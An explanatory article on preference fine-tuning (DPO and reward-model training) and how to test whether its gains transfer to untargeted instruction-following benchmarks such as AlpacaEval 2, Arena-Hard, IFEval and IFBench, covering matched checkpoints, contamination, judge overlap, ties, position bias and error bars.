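# Whether gains from preference fine-tuning transfer to instruction-following benchmarks it did not target

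## Preference fine-tuning and the benchmarks used to judge it

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements of which of two or more answers is better. It usually comes after the developer has trained the model to predict text from a very large body of writing and then to imitate example answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers use it partly because judgements of relative quality are often easier to collect than expert examples of good answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) noted in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

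Developers commonly report that preference fine-tuning raised a model's scores on general instruction-following benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a fixed scoring method. The training often did not target those benchmarks. To weigh such a report, a reader needs to know what the training changes and what the benchmarks measure.

### From two answers to a changed model

For example, a user might ask for a tiramisu recipe. The SFT model answers twice, and the answers differ because it picks its words partly at random. One gives quantities and steps in order, while the other omits the chilling time. A person, or another language model standing in for a person, marks the first as better. The developer repeats this over thousands of prompts to build a dataset that pairs each prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training then shifts probability towards the preferred answers.

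Many developers reuse comparisons that others have collected. In *LSC-DPO*, for example, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) put two open eight-billion-parameter models through SFT and then trained them on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The preferences then reflect the dataset creators' choice of prompts and labellers.

To learn from these marks, a developer needs an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

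$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to the same prompt $x$, and the left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$. The answers have unobserved quality scores $r_1$ and $r_2$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both would not change it. Comparisons of this kind therefore carry no information about how good an answer is in absolute terms.

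The older way to use the formula is to train a reward model, a second network that scores single answers. The developer fits its scores $r_\phi$ so that preferred answers score higher than rejected ones, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to get higher scores. The objective subtracts a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it learned from, and that without the penalty the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

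Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, dispenses with the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their starting point is that the penalised objective has a known best solution. In that solution the probability of each answer equals its probability under the SFT model, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward $r$ gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the language model's own probabilities:

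$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over the preference dataset $\mathcal{D}$. $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model, assigns to the same answer. $\Delta(y)$ is therefore positive if training has made $y$ more likely and negative if it has made $y$ less likely. As before, $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference.

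At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on the tiramisu pair is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the complete recipe and halves that of the other, the expression inside $\sigma$ rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.626. The loss would fall just as far if both recipes became less likely, provided the rejected recipe's probability fell by a factor four times as large. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the most weight in each update. A pair's weight shrinks as its gap widens, and Qu and colleagues try to slow this by adjusting $\beta$ during training.

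Neither route's training objective has a term for following instructions. Both train the model towards whatever the labellers preferred, which might be complete recipes or just longer ones.

### Human votes and the judges that stand in for them

The most direct way to test a chat model is to ask people which answers they prefer. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which models wrote them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described the site after its first month, when it had about 30,000 votes. By June 2026 it had more than 10 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Arena ranks models from these votes with the same Bradley-Terry formula, but the hidden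 score belongs to a model instead of a single answer.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) treat Arena as a "silver standard". It was the largest public collection of human judgements of chat models, but they suspect that its voters attend more to surface features than to qualities such as factual accuracy. Arena is also too slow and expensive for developers who want to test every checkpoint (saved version of a model in training). Judged benchmarks approximate it cheaply by using a fixed set of prompts and replacing the human voters with a language model.

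MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues built alongside Arena, has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Each question has two turns. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge model usually grades each answer by itself on a scale from 1 to 10, and papers report the average. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgments matched human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

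AlpacaEval 2 has 805 single-turn instructions, chosen to represent what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford. For each instruction, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares the evaluated model's answer with a fixed baseline answer from GPT-4 Turbo and estimates the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these estimates. Dubois and colleagues added a length-controlled version, which estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

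Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Arena. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, began with 200,000 user queries, removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English text, and sorted the rest into some 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo scored each query by how many of seven qualities it had, including specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. The researchers dropped queries that scored below six and topics with a low average score, then drew two queries from each of 250 remaining topics to make the 500 queries of the first version. The judge writes its own solution before comparing the two answers, and evaluates each pair in both orders. Version 2 reports separate scores for hard prompts and creative writing.

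These benchmarks differ a good deal in how well they distinguish between models. Li and colleagues compared 20 leading models in pairs and counted a pair as separated when the models' 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the pairs, length-controlled AlpacaEval 83.2% and MT-Bench 22.6%. Li and colleagues say this matters when comparing checkpoints from a single training run, and comparing a model before and after preference fine-tuning is one such case.

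All three benchmarks agree closely with Arena, though the correlation depends on the models in the sample. Across those 20 models, the rank correlation was 0.93 for Arena-Hard, 0.92 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.90 for MT-Bench, while Dubois and colleagues reported 0.98 for length-controlled AlpacaEval across 38 models. These correlations measure how well a benchmark orders many different models, and are weaker evidence that a new version of one model would win more human votes because it scores a few points higher than the old one.

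### Constraints that a program can check

The other family of benchmarks needs no judge. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built IFEval from 25 templates for instructions that a short program can verify, such as answering in at least a given number of words, using no commas, or putting the whole output in JSON format. They added one to three of these instructions to each base request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, then edited the results by hand. The final set has 541 prompts.

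Prompt-level accuracy counts a prompt as passed only if the answer meets every constraint in it, whereas instruction-level accuracy counts each constraint separately. Each measure has a strict version, which checks the answer as written, and a loose version, which also accepts an answer that passes after the program removes bold or italic marks, the first line or the last line. The loose version exists because an opening pleasantry can make an otherwise correct answer fail. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% on strict prompt-level accuracy and 83.6% on strict instruction-level accuracy.

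IFEval's program checks only the constraint. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. The sample answer names John Gamgee, London and 1876, and passes, but an answer with the wrong name would also pass if it stayed within the limit.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, observed that many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, some with as few as two billion parameters, and argued that developers had overfitted their models to its 25 templates. Their replacement, IFBench, has 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Its 300 prompts attach these constraints to unreleased user requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and human annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. At publication, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet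 both scored below 50%.

### Which of these are still in use

Researchers were still using all six benchmarks in the autumn of 2026, but the conditions for using them have changed, most of all for AlpacaEval. Its official leaderboard dates from 27 December 2024 and covers none of the frontier models of 2026, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a vendor's glossary page. Papers on training methods continue to report AlpacaEval scores. Qu and colleagues did so in October 2026, and *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) kept the original GPT-4 Turbo judge. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), from November, used GPT-4o instead and warned that its numbers are not comparable with the public leaderboard or with other papers. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) noted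 that OpenAI has deprecated the older GPT-4 models that several benchmarks specify as judges. More substitutions are therefore likely. AlpacaEval scores from 2024 and late 2026 may come from different judges, so the gap between them may have little to do with the models.

MT-Bench appears in Qu and colleagues' paper and in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026). *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used version 2 of Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as judge.

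The program-checked benchmarks have aged better in one respect, since checking a word count does not depend on which models OpenAI still offers. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (November 2026) ran the full IFEval set with its official checker. Ai2 (2026), the institute that developed IFBench, reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had added it to its composite Intelligence Index in 2025. The firm's *AI Model Evaluations* does not list IFBench among the tests used in version 5.0.1 of the index, although the firm still keeps a results page for it.

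Arena is the most active of the six. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists new entries on the text leaderboard as late as 22 October 2026. It also records a correction in May for two biases in a new stream of votes, including a tendency to favour the model on the left of the screen.

### The question these scores raise

In Tülu 3, a family of open models from Ai2, a single preference stage raised some benchmark scores much more than others. Pyatkin and colleagues report that the eight-billion-parameter SFT model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a model as the judge, rose from 12.4 to 33.5 after DPO. Its IFEval score rose from 72.8 to 81.1, and its IFBench score from 20.7 to 25.5. IFEval was hardly untargeted, because Pyatkin and colleagues count Tülu 3 among the models whose developers generated training data specifically for precise instruction following. IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints,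 did not yet exist when Ai2 trained the model.

A model trained on one set of preferences may score higher on a benchmark the training did not target because it follows instructions better, or only because its answers more closely match the judge's preferences. Constraint scores cannot settle which explanation is right, since they leave out most of what makes an answer good.

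## Setting up a comparison that can show transfer

Preference fine-tuning raised a score only if the same model would have scored lower without it. The best stand-in for that model is the checkpoint where the preference stage began, normally the SFT model. A fair test therefore compares matched checkpoints (two versions of one model that differ only in the preference stage) and evaluates both under the same conditions.

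### Matching the conditions

Both checkpoints need the same prompts, chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's), sampling settings (which control how randomly a model picks its words) and limit on answer length. Preference-tuned models tend to write longer answers, so a low limit cuts off more of their answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later family of open models from Ai2, uses one configuration for all the chat models it compares. The sampling temperature is 0.6, the limit is 32,768 tokens (word pieces), and any reasoning text is removed before scoring.

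The program that extracts the final answer must also stay the same. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) found in *Tülu 3* that accepting three answer formats instead of one on MATH, a set of competition problems, sometimes raised scores by up to 10 points. If the program accepted only one format, a model that had only learned that format would appear to have improved at mathematics.

Even an unchanged model rarely gets the same score twice. The Olmo team evaluated 14 models three times each and found average standard deviations of 1.24 points on AlpacaEval, 0.88 on IFEval and 0.25 on MATH. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. If the noise is roughly normal, two equally good checkpoints will differ by more than 3.4 points on AlpacaEval about one time in twenty. Averaging three runs of each reduces that margin to 2 points. These figures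 don't include variation between training runs, so a developer who has the resources should also repeat the preference stage with different random seeds.

A matched pair shows the effect of the whole preference stage, which adds new prompts and new answers as well as comparisons between answers. A third checkpoint, made by training the SFT model further on the preferred answers alone, can separate the effect of the comparisons from that of the new data. When the Olmo team did more SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model, their reasoning model got worse, but the same kind of answers became useful for DPO once the team paired them with poorer ones. The gain in that case came from the contrast between answers.

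### What other comparisons measure instead

Comparing a preference-tuned model with a different model mixes the effect of the tuning with every other difference between them. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to four starting models of seven to nine billion parameters. Before DPO, the models' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 5.3% to 52.6%, a spread larger than the gain from DPO on any of them. An SFT model built on Llama 3 8B rose from 6.1% to 16.9% with DPO, while Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B scored 28.4% before DPO. Comparing the 16.9% with the 28.4% would suggest that DPO lowered the win rate by about 11 points, although it raised the SFT model's win rate by about that much.

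Published scores may also differ because the models were evaluated differently. Lambert and colleagues reported a length-controlled win rate of 29.0% on AlpacaEval 2 for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, while *Olmo 3* reports 23.0% for the same model. They always chose the most probable next token and stopped at 8,192 tokens, whereas *Olmo 3* sampled at random and allowed four times the length. A change of judge could also produce such a gap.

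The Olmo team found a larger discrepancy with Rnj-1 Instruct, a model from Essential AI. Essential AI reported 43.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but the Olmo team measured 16.1%. They attributed the gap to Rnj-1's tendency to answer with code, which their set-up for chat tasks did not run, and left the model out of their tables. If a developer had compared a new checkpoint tested in the Olmo set-up with Rnj-1's published score, part of the difference would have come from the Olmo set-up not running code.

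### Degrees of being untargeted

A matched comparison shows that training changed a benchmark score, but whether the change counts as transfer depends on how much the benchmark has in common with the training.

The least demanding test of transfer uses new prompts of a familiar kind. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained Olmo 3 7B on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, as much as on the half whose rewrites it had trained on. Accuracy on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, stayed at about 28%. This may not mean that the training failed to transfer, since guessing would give about 24% and the model may have been too weak at the task to show any benefit. In the same experiment with programming problems, the score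 on a related benchmark did rise, from 55% to 67%. Only a different benchmark can show whether a gain on unseen questions from a familiar source extends further.

Even small changes to a familiar requirement can lower a model's score. Pyatkin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on IFEval's constraints, but with different numbers from those in the test. For example, the maximum number of sentences ranged from 20 to 40 in training and from 1 to 20 in the test. This model scored consistently lower than models whose training had covered the tested range.

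IFBench is a harder test of transfer because it uses new types of requirement. *LIFT* (2026) introduces a benchmark that differs even more from IFEval, with constraints on what an answer includes and constraints that apply to only part of the answer. A new domain is a larger change still, as when a developer trains on everyday chat and tests on mathematics.

The scoring method can change too. If a score rises under a model judge and also under a program or a human reader, the model judge's preferences are unlikely to explain the whole gain. A benchmark can differ from the training setup in only some of these respects. Arena-Hard, for example, may contain prompts unlike any in the training data but use the same judge that labelled that data.

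### Tülu 3's held-out suite

When Ai2 developed Tülu 3 in 2024, Lambert and colleagues divided their benchmarks into a development set and an unseen set. They consulted the development set, which included IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 and MATH, while choosing data and settings. They did not look at scores on the unseen set until they had finished. Every skill except safety had at least one benchmark in each set, and both instruction-following benchmarks in the development set had a counterpart in the unseen set.

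Lambert and colleagues paired IFEval with IFEval-OOD ("out of distribution"), which they built in the same way but with 52 different constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. The final eight-billion-parameter model scored 82.4% on IFEval and 24.3% on IFEval-OOD. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 83.2% and 27.8%. They found similar gaps in the other models they tested and concluded that models generally overfit to IFEval.

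The gap alone does not prove this, because the new constraints may be harder. An experiment on the SFT data gives better evidence. The team had used GPT-4o to write about 30,000 training prompts around IFEval's 25 constraint types. When they left these out, along with synthetic math and coding problems made in a similar way, the SFT model's IFEval score fell from 72.8% to 53.6%, while its IFEval-OOD score barely changed, from 17.6% to 18.0%. The data that added about 19 points on IFEval therefore did not help with unfamiliar constraints. The later DPO stage, by contrast, raised both scores in the smaller model.

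AlpacaEval 2's counterpart was HREF, which covers 11 kinds of task and uses answers written by people. Tülu 3 8B beat Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, by 34.5% to 24.2%, but lost to it on HREF, by 32.7% to 38.5%. Lambert and colleagues suggest this is because the two benchmarks contain different mixes of instructions. The scoring may also have contributed, since HREF's judge and baseline are both Llama 3.1 models, and judge models can give higher scores to answers from their own family.

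### The gap between IFEval and IFBench

In 2025 Pyatkin and colleagues repeated the test on a wider range of models with IFBench and found the same pattern. The Olmo team then ran both benchmarks on many released models in a single set-up. These are some of their results, in per cent:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.1 | 27.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.4 | 31.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81.9 | 36.7 |
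| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning off | 87.5 | 31.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning on | 86.5 | 37.3 |
| K2-V2 70B | 68.7 | 46.3 |

K2-V2 has the second-lowest IFEval score of the six models but the highest IFBench score. If IFBench were only harder, every model would score lower on it, but their order would be roughly the same. Between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, the IFEval score rose by 23 points and the IFBench score by less than 4. This pattern is consistent with developers having trained for IFEval's particular constraints, but most of them do not publish the data needed to settle the question.

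General ability alone does not close the gap either. In May 2026, Ai2 reported that Claude Opus 4.7 ranked near the top of Artificial Analysis' general index, yet the leading Claude models scored only 54% to 59% on IFBench.

### How a benchmark stops being untargeted

One route is training data that resembles the benchmark. Developers usually search their data for runs of words that also appear in the test, but this misses questions that pose the same problem in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues tried the published methods on such duplicates in Olmo 3's training data, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them. Comparing matched checkpoints gives some protection against duplicates in the pretraining or SFT data, because both checkpoints have seen them, but none against duplicates in the preference data, where Spiesberger and colleagues also found rewordings of test problems.

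IFBench is less unfamiliar than it was. Pyatkin and colleagues released it with 29 training constraints, which do not appear in the test but were designed to teach the skills it measures, such as counting and copying. Scores have also risen considerably since then, and the best is now 83.3%, by Grok 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page. Anyone who uses IFBench as an unseen test in late 2026 should check whether the SFT or preference data includes constraints like those 29.

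A developer can also target a benchmark without training on anything like it, by using it to choose between checkpoints. In Tülu 3's final stage, Lambert and colleagues evaluated the model every 100 steps and kept the eight-billion-parameter checkpoint that did best overall on MATH and IFEval. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their IFEval scores vary with the standard deviation of 0.88 that the Olmo team measured, the highest score will on average be about 1.4 points above their true score. An SFT checkpoint tested once gets no such boost, so the comparison favours the trained model even if training did not improve it. Testing the chosen checkpoint again removes this bias, but selection may also have favoured a checkpoint that really does fit the benchmark's particular prompts, and retesting does not remove that advantage.

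Finally, if the model that judges the benchmark also labelled the preference data, the training has targeted the benchmark's scoring, even if the data and the benchmark share no prompts. It is also common for the labeller and the judge to be different models from the same developer, which is a weaker form of the same problem. For example, GPT-4o labelled preferences for Tülu 3, and AlpacaEval 2's standard judge is GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model.

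### A test plan for an eight-billion-parameter model

Suppose a developer has an SFT model of this size and 60,000 comparisons of answers to everyday chat requests, labelled by GPT-4.1. The developer first searches the comparisons for prompts that match the chosen benchmarks in meaning as well as wording, then fixes the length of the DPO run and commits to testing its last checkpoint. The developer trains three DPO models with different seeds and one control model by SFT on the preferred answers, then runs three tests on these four models and the original SFT model.

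The judged benchmark is Arena-Hard, with a judge from a company other than OpenAI. It can show whether, on realistic requests, a judge that had no part in the labelling prefers the new answers. The developer also records answer lengths, because longer answers alone may raise the score. Arena-Hard is a poor guide to whether the model obeyed precise instructions. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested 22 judge models on ranking answers by how well they followed instructions, and identifies failure to detect broken constraints as a main weakness. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, reached a rank correlation of 0.609 with the correct order, compared with 0.755 for people.

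IFBench fills that gap, since programs check its constraints and the chat data contains no similar constraints. With only 300 prompts, though, it cannot detect small gains. Say the SFT model passes 75 prompts and the DPO model passes 90, a rise of 5 points. The DPO model might have passed 35 prompts that the SFT model failed, and failed 20 that the SFT model passed. The standard error of the difference is then about $\sqrt{35+20}/300$, or 2.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from just above zero to nearly 10 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of prompts would raise the standard error to 3.6 points, and the interval would include zero.

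MATH is useful mainly for detecting a loss of ability. Training on everyday chat comparisons is unlikely to make a model better at competition problems, so a higher score would need a check of the answers before being credited to better reasoning. A lower score would suggest that the training had reduced some ability. In either case, the first thing to check is format. Tülu 3's models had learned to write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and kept doing so on an unseen test that did not ask for it. Lambert and colleagues found that this often disrupted the models' working and caused the scoring program to miss their answers.

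If scores on Arena-Hard and IFBench both rise and MATH holds steady, the developer has fair evidence of transfer, provided the SFT control improves less. If the control improves as much, training on the preferred answers was enough and the comparisons added little. A rise on Arena-Hard alone is harder to interpret, because the answers may have become clearer or more useful in ways that IFBench does not check, or may just suit the judge better.

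## Computing a win rate with a model judge

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both reduce hundreds of comparisons to a single percentage. Seemingly minor choices, such as how to count ties, can change that percentage by several points, which is as large as the gains reported for many training methods.

### From a prompt to a score

The evaluated model $m$ and the baseline $b$ each answer every prompt in the benchmark. The baseline usually needs to do this only once, because the evaluator can reuse its stored answers for every later model. For each prompt, a script then fills in a fixed template with the prompt, the two answers under short labels, and a request to say which answer is better.

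The evaluator can read the judge's reply as a choice or as a probability. Arena-Hard's judge chooses among five verdicts, which range from a clear win for one answer to a clear win for the other, with a tie in the middle. AlpacaEval 2 uses the probabilities the judge assigns to the two answers' labels. If the judge gives the label of $m$'s answer a probability of 0.6 and the other label 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, then $m$ scores 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

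Probabilities preserve how close each comparison was. If the judge gives $m$ a probability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three prompts, the average is 60%, but counting choices gives two wins out of three, or 67%. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that probabilities produced more accurate model ratings than counted wins. Probabilities are most useful when the judge answers immediately. If it writes its reasoning first, that reasoning often already implies a verdict, so the label's probability mainly reflects that particular reasoning.

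With either kind of reply, the win rate is the average over the $N$ prompts:

$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the judge's probability of preferring $m$'s answer to prompt $x_i$. If the judge outputs only a choice, $f$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Dubois and colleagues point out that a model compared with itself scores 50%, and that swapping the two models turns a score of $w$ into $100 - w$.

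Both properties are good checks on an evaluation script. Suppose the script always shows $m$ first and the judge picks the first of two identical answers 60% of the time. The baseline would then score 60% against itself, so the evaluator would notice the problem before testing any new model.

### Ties

Suppose the judge can declare ties, and $m$ gets 400 wins, 100 ties and 305 losses on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 450/805, or 55.9%. Dropping ties gives 400/705, or 56.7%. Counting ties as losses would give 400/805, or 49.7%, making the better model look slightly worse than the baseline. It would also break the swap property, since the baseline would score 37.9% and the two scores would add up to less than 100%.

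Dropping ties always moves the score away from 50%, and the effect grows with the number of ties. With 200 wins, 500 ties and 105 losses, the half-win rule again gives 55.9%, but dropping the ties gives 65.6%. The second figure measures only how often $m$ wins when the judge sees a difference. Readers may take it to mean that users would notice an improvement on most prompts, even though the judge saw no difference on 62% of them.

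*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) counts a tie as half a win, while *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) drops ties. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately lets readers apply either rule. Xu and colleagues found that allowing ties made their judges more sensitive to the order of the answers, which is one reason to forbid them.

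### The order of the answers

If the judge prefers $m$ on 70% of prompts when its answer comes first and on 50% when it comes second, averaging over both orders gives 60%. Using only one order would make the score 10 points too high or too low, depending on whether $m$ came first or second.

AlpacaEval picks the order at random for each prompt. This also gives 60% on average and needs one call to the judge per prompt instead of two, but it adds noise because each prompt's score depends partly on which order was picked.

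Some evaluators run both orders and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) does this and finds little position bias in recent judges. If the judge only picks a winner and ties count as half a win, this is the same as averaging the two orders, since a win and a loss average to 0.5. The two methods differ when the judge gives probabilities. If $m$ gets 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, averaging gives 0.65 but the tie rule gives 0.5. Dropping ties under this rule removes every prompt where the order changed the verdict, and those are likely the prompts where the answers were closest in quality.

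### Sampling error

A benchmark's prompts are a sample of the requests that people might make, so another equally good set of prompts would give a somewhat different win rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the per-prompt scores divided by $\sqrt{N}$. When every score is 0 or 1 and the win rate is a fraction $p$, this becomes

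$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For 805 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 1.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends 3.5 points either side of the score. Ties and probabilities reduce the standard error because they are scored between 0 and 1, so the scores vary less than if every prompt were a win or a loss. In the example with 400 wins, 100 ties and 305 losses, the standard error is 1.6 points and the interval runs from 52.7% to 59.1%.

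The formula assumes that the scores are independent. When an evaluator runs both orders, the two judgments of the same pair of answers usually agree, so treating all 1,610 judgments as independent gives a standard error of 1.2 points, which is too small. The safe method is to average the judgments for each prompt and then compute the standard error over the 805 averages.

The formula needs more care on small benchmarks because it relies on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages of many observations behave. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the theorem does not describe the uncertainty adequately with fewer than a few hundred prompts. This concern applies to MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions.

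### Comparing two checkpoints prompt by prompt

Suppose an SFT checkpoint and a DPO checkpoint have win rates of 48% and 52% against the same third model on 805 prompts. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the two were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 2.5 points, and the 95% interval for the 4-point gain would run from about −1 to 9.

As in the earlier IFBench example, however, the scores are not independent, because both checkpoints answered the same prompts. They also faced the same baseline answers, so if the baseline's answer to one prompt is excellent, both are likely to lose. Subtracting one checkpoint's score from the other's on each prompt removes this shared variation. The standard error of the gain is then the standard deviation of the 805 differences divided by $\sqrt{805}$, which Miller shows is equivalent to

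$$\text{SE}_{\text{gain}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the checkpoints' scores across prompts. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.8 points and the interval runs from 0.5 to 7.5. The developer now has evidence of a gain without having run any more comparisons. Two checkpoints from the same training run may well be more strongly correlated than this, which would narrow the interval further.

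*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, using the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The runs were indistinguishable in an unpaired analysis. When Wang compared them task by task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors. It rose to 3.5 when Wang also averaged each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints of each run.

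The averaging helped because a model's answer to the same prompt varies between attempts. Wang calls this variation prediction noise and finds that, in paired comparisons, it is typically larger than data noise, which comes from the choice of prompts. A developer can reduce prediction noise by sampling several answers per prompt. In an example from Miller with pass-or-fail scores and evenly spread difficulty, two answers per prompt reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers reduces it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under test.

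### What separate training seeds add

Error bars computed from prompts apply only to the two checkpoints that the developer tested. They don't indicate whether the same training recipe would produce the gain again with a different random seed, which changes, for example, the order of the training data.

Suppose three DPO runs with different seeds beat the SFT checkpoint by 1, 3 and 5 points. The mean gain is 3 points, with a standard deviation of 2. Because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, the 95% interval for the recipe's average gain is wide, from about −2 to 8. Although all three runs improved, they don't rule out an average gain of zero.

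Error bars computed over prompts are still needed when training is repeated with different seeds. As Wang notes, changing the training seed leaves the prompts the same, so the spread between runs does not include data noise, which comes from the choice of prompts. A recipe could gain exactly 3 points in every run because it happens to suit the benchmark's 805 prompts.

### Choosing the baseline

The simplest way to compare two checkpoints is to use one as the baseline for the other. The judge sees both answers to each prompt, so the results are paired by prompt, and a 50% win rate means no difference. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) recommends this whenever there is a natural model to compare against. For a claim about preference fine-tuning, that model is the SFT checkpoint. With three models, such as the SFT checkpoint,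 a DPO model and a control, the paper recommends comparing every pair, which takes no more judgments than comparing all three with an outside model.

Scoring each checkpoint against a third model as the baseline lets readers compare the results with those of other papers, if the judge and settings match. But it uses prompts less efficiently than comparing the checkpoints directly. A prompt helps to separate two checkpoints only if they get different verdicts on it, and when both beat the baseline's answer, the verdicts don't show which checkpoint's answer was better.

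Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured this loss on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard version 2, using each of 22 models in turn as the baseline for the others. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat every other model on about 500 prompts. With o3 as the baseline, only 45% of prompts on average separated a given pair of models, compared with 61% for the best baseline, o3 Mini. Rankings based on o3 also agreed least with the ranking from all head-to-head comparisons, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The highest correlation, 0.96, came from using Gemma 3 27B, a model in the middle of the group.

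They then calculated how many prompts an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting that one model is better, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The test uses only decisive prompts, on which the two models get different verdicts.

| Better model's share of decisive prompts | Decisive prompts needed | Total prompts with o3 Mini as baseline | Total prompts with o3 as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
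| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

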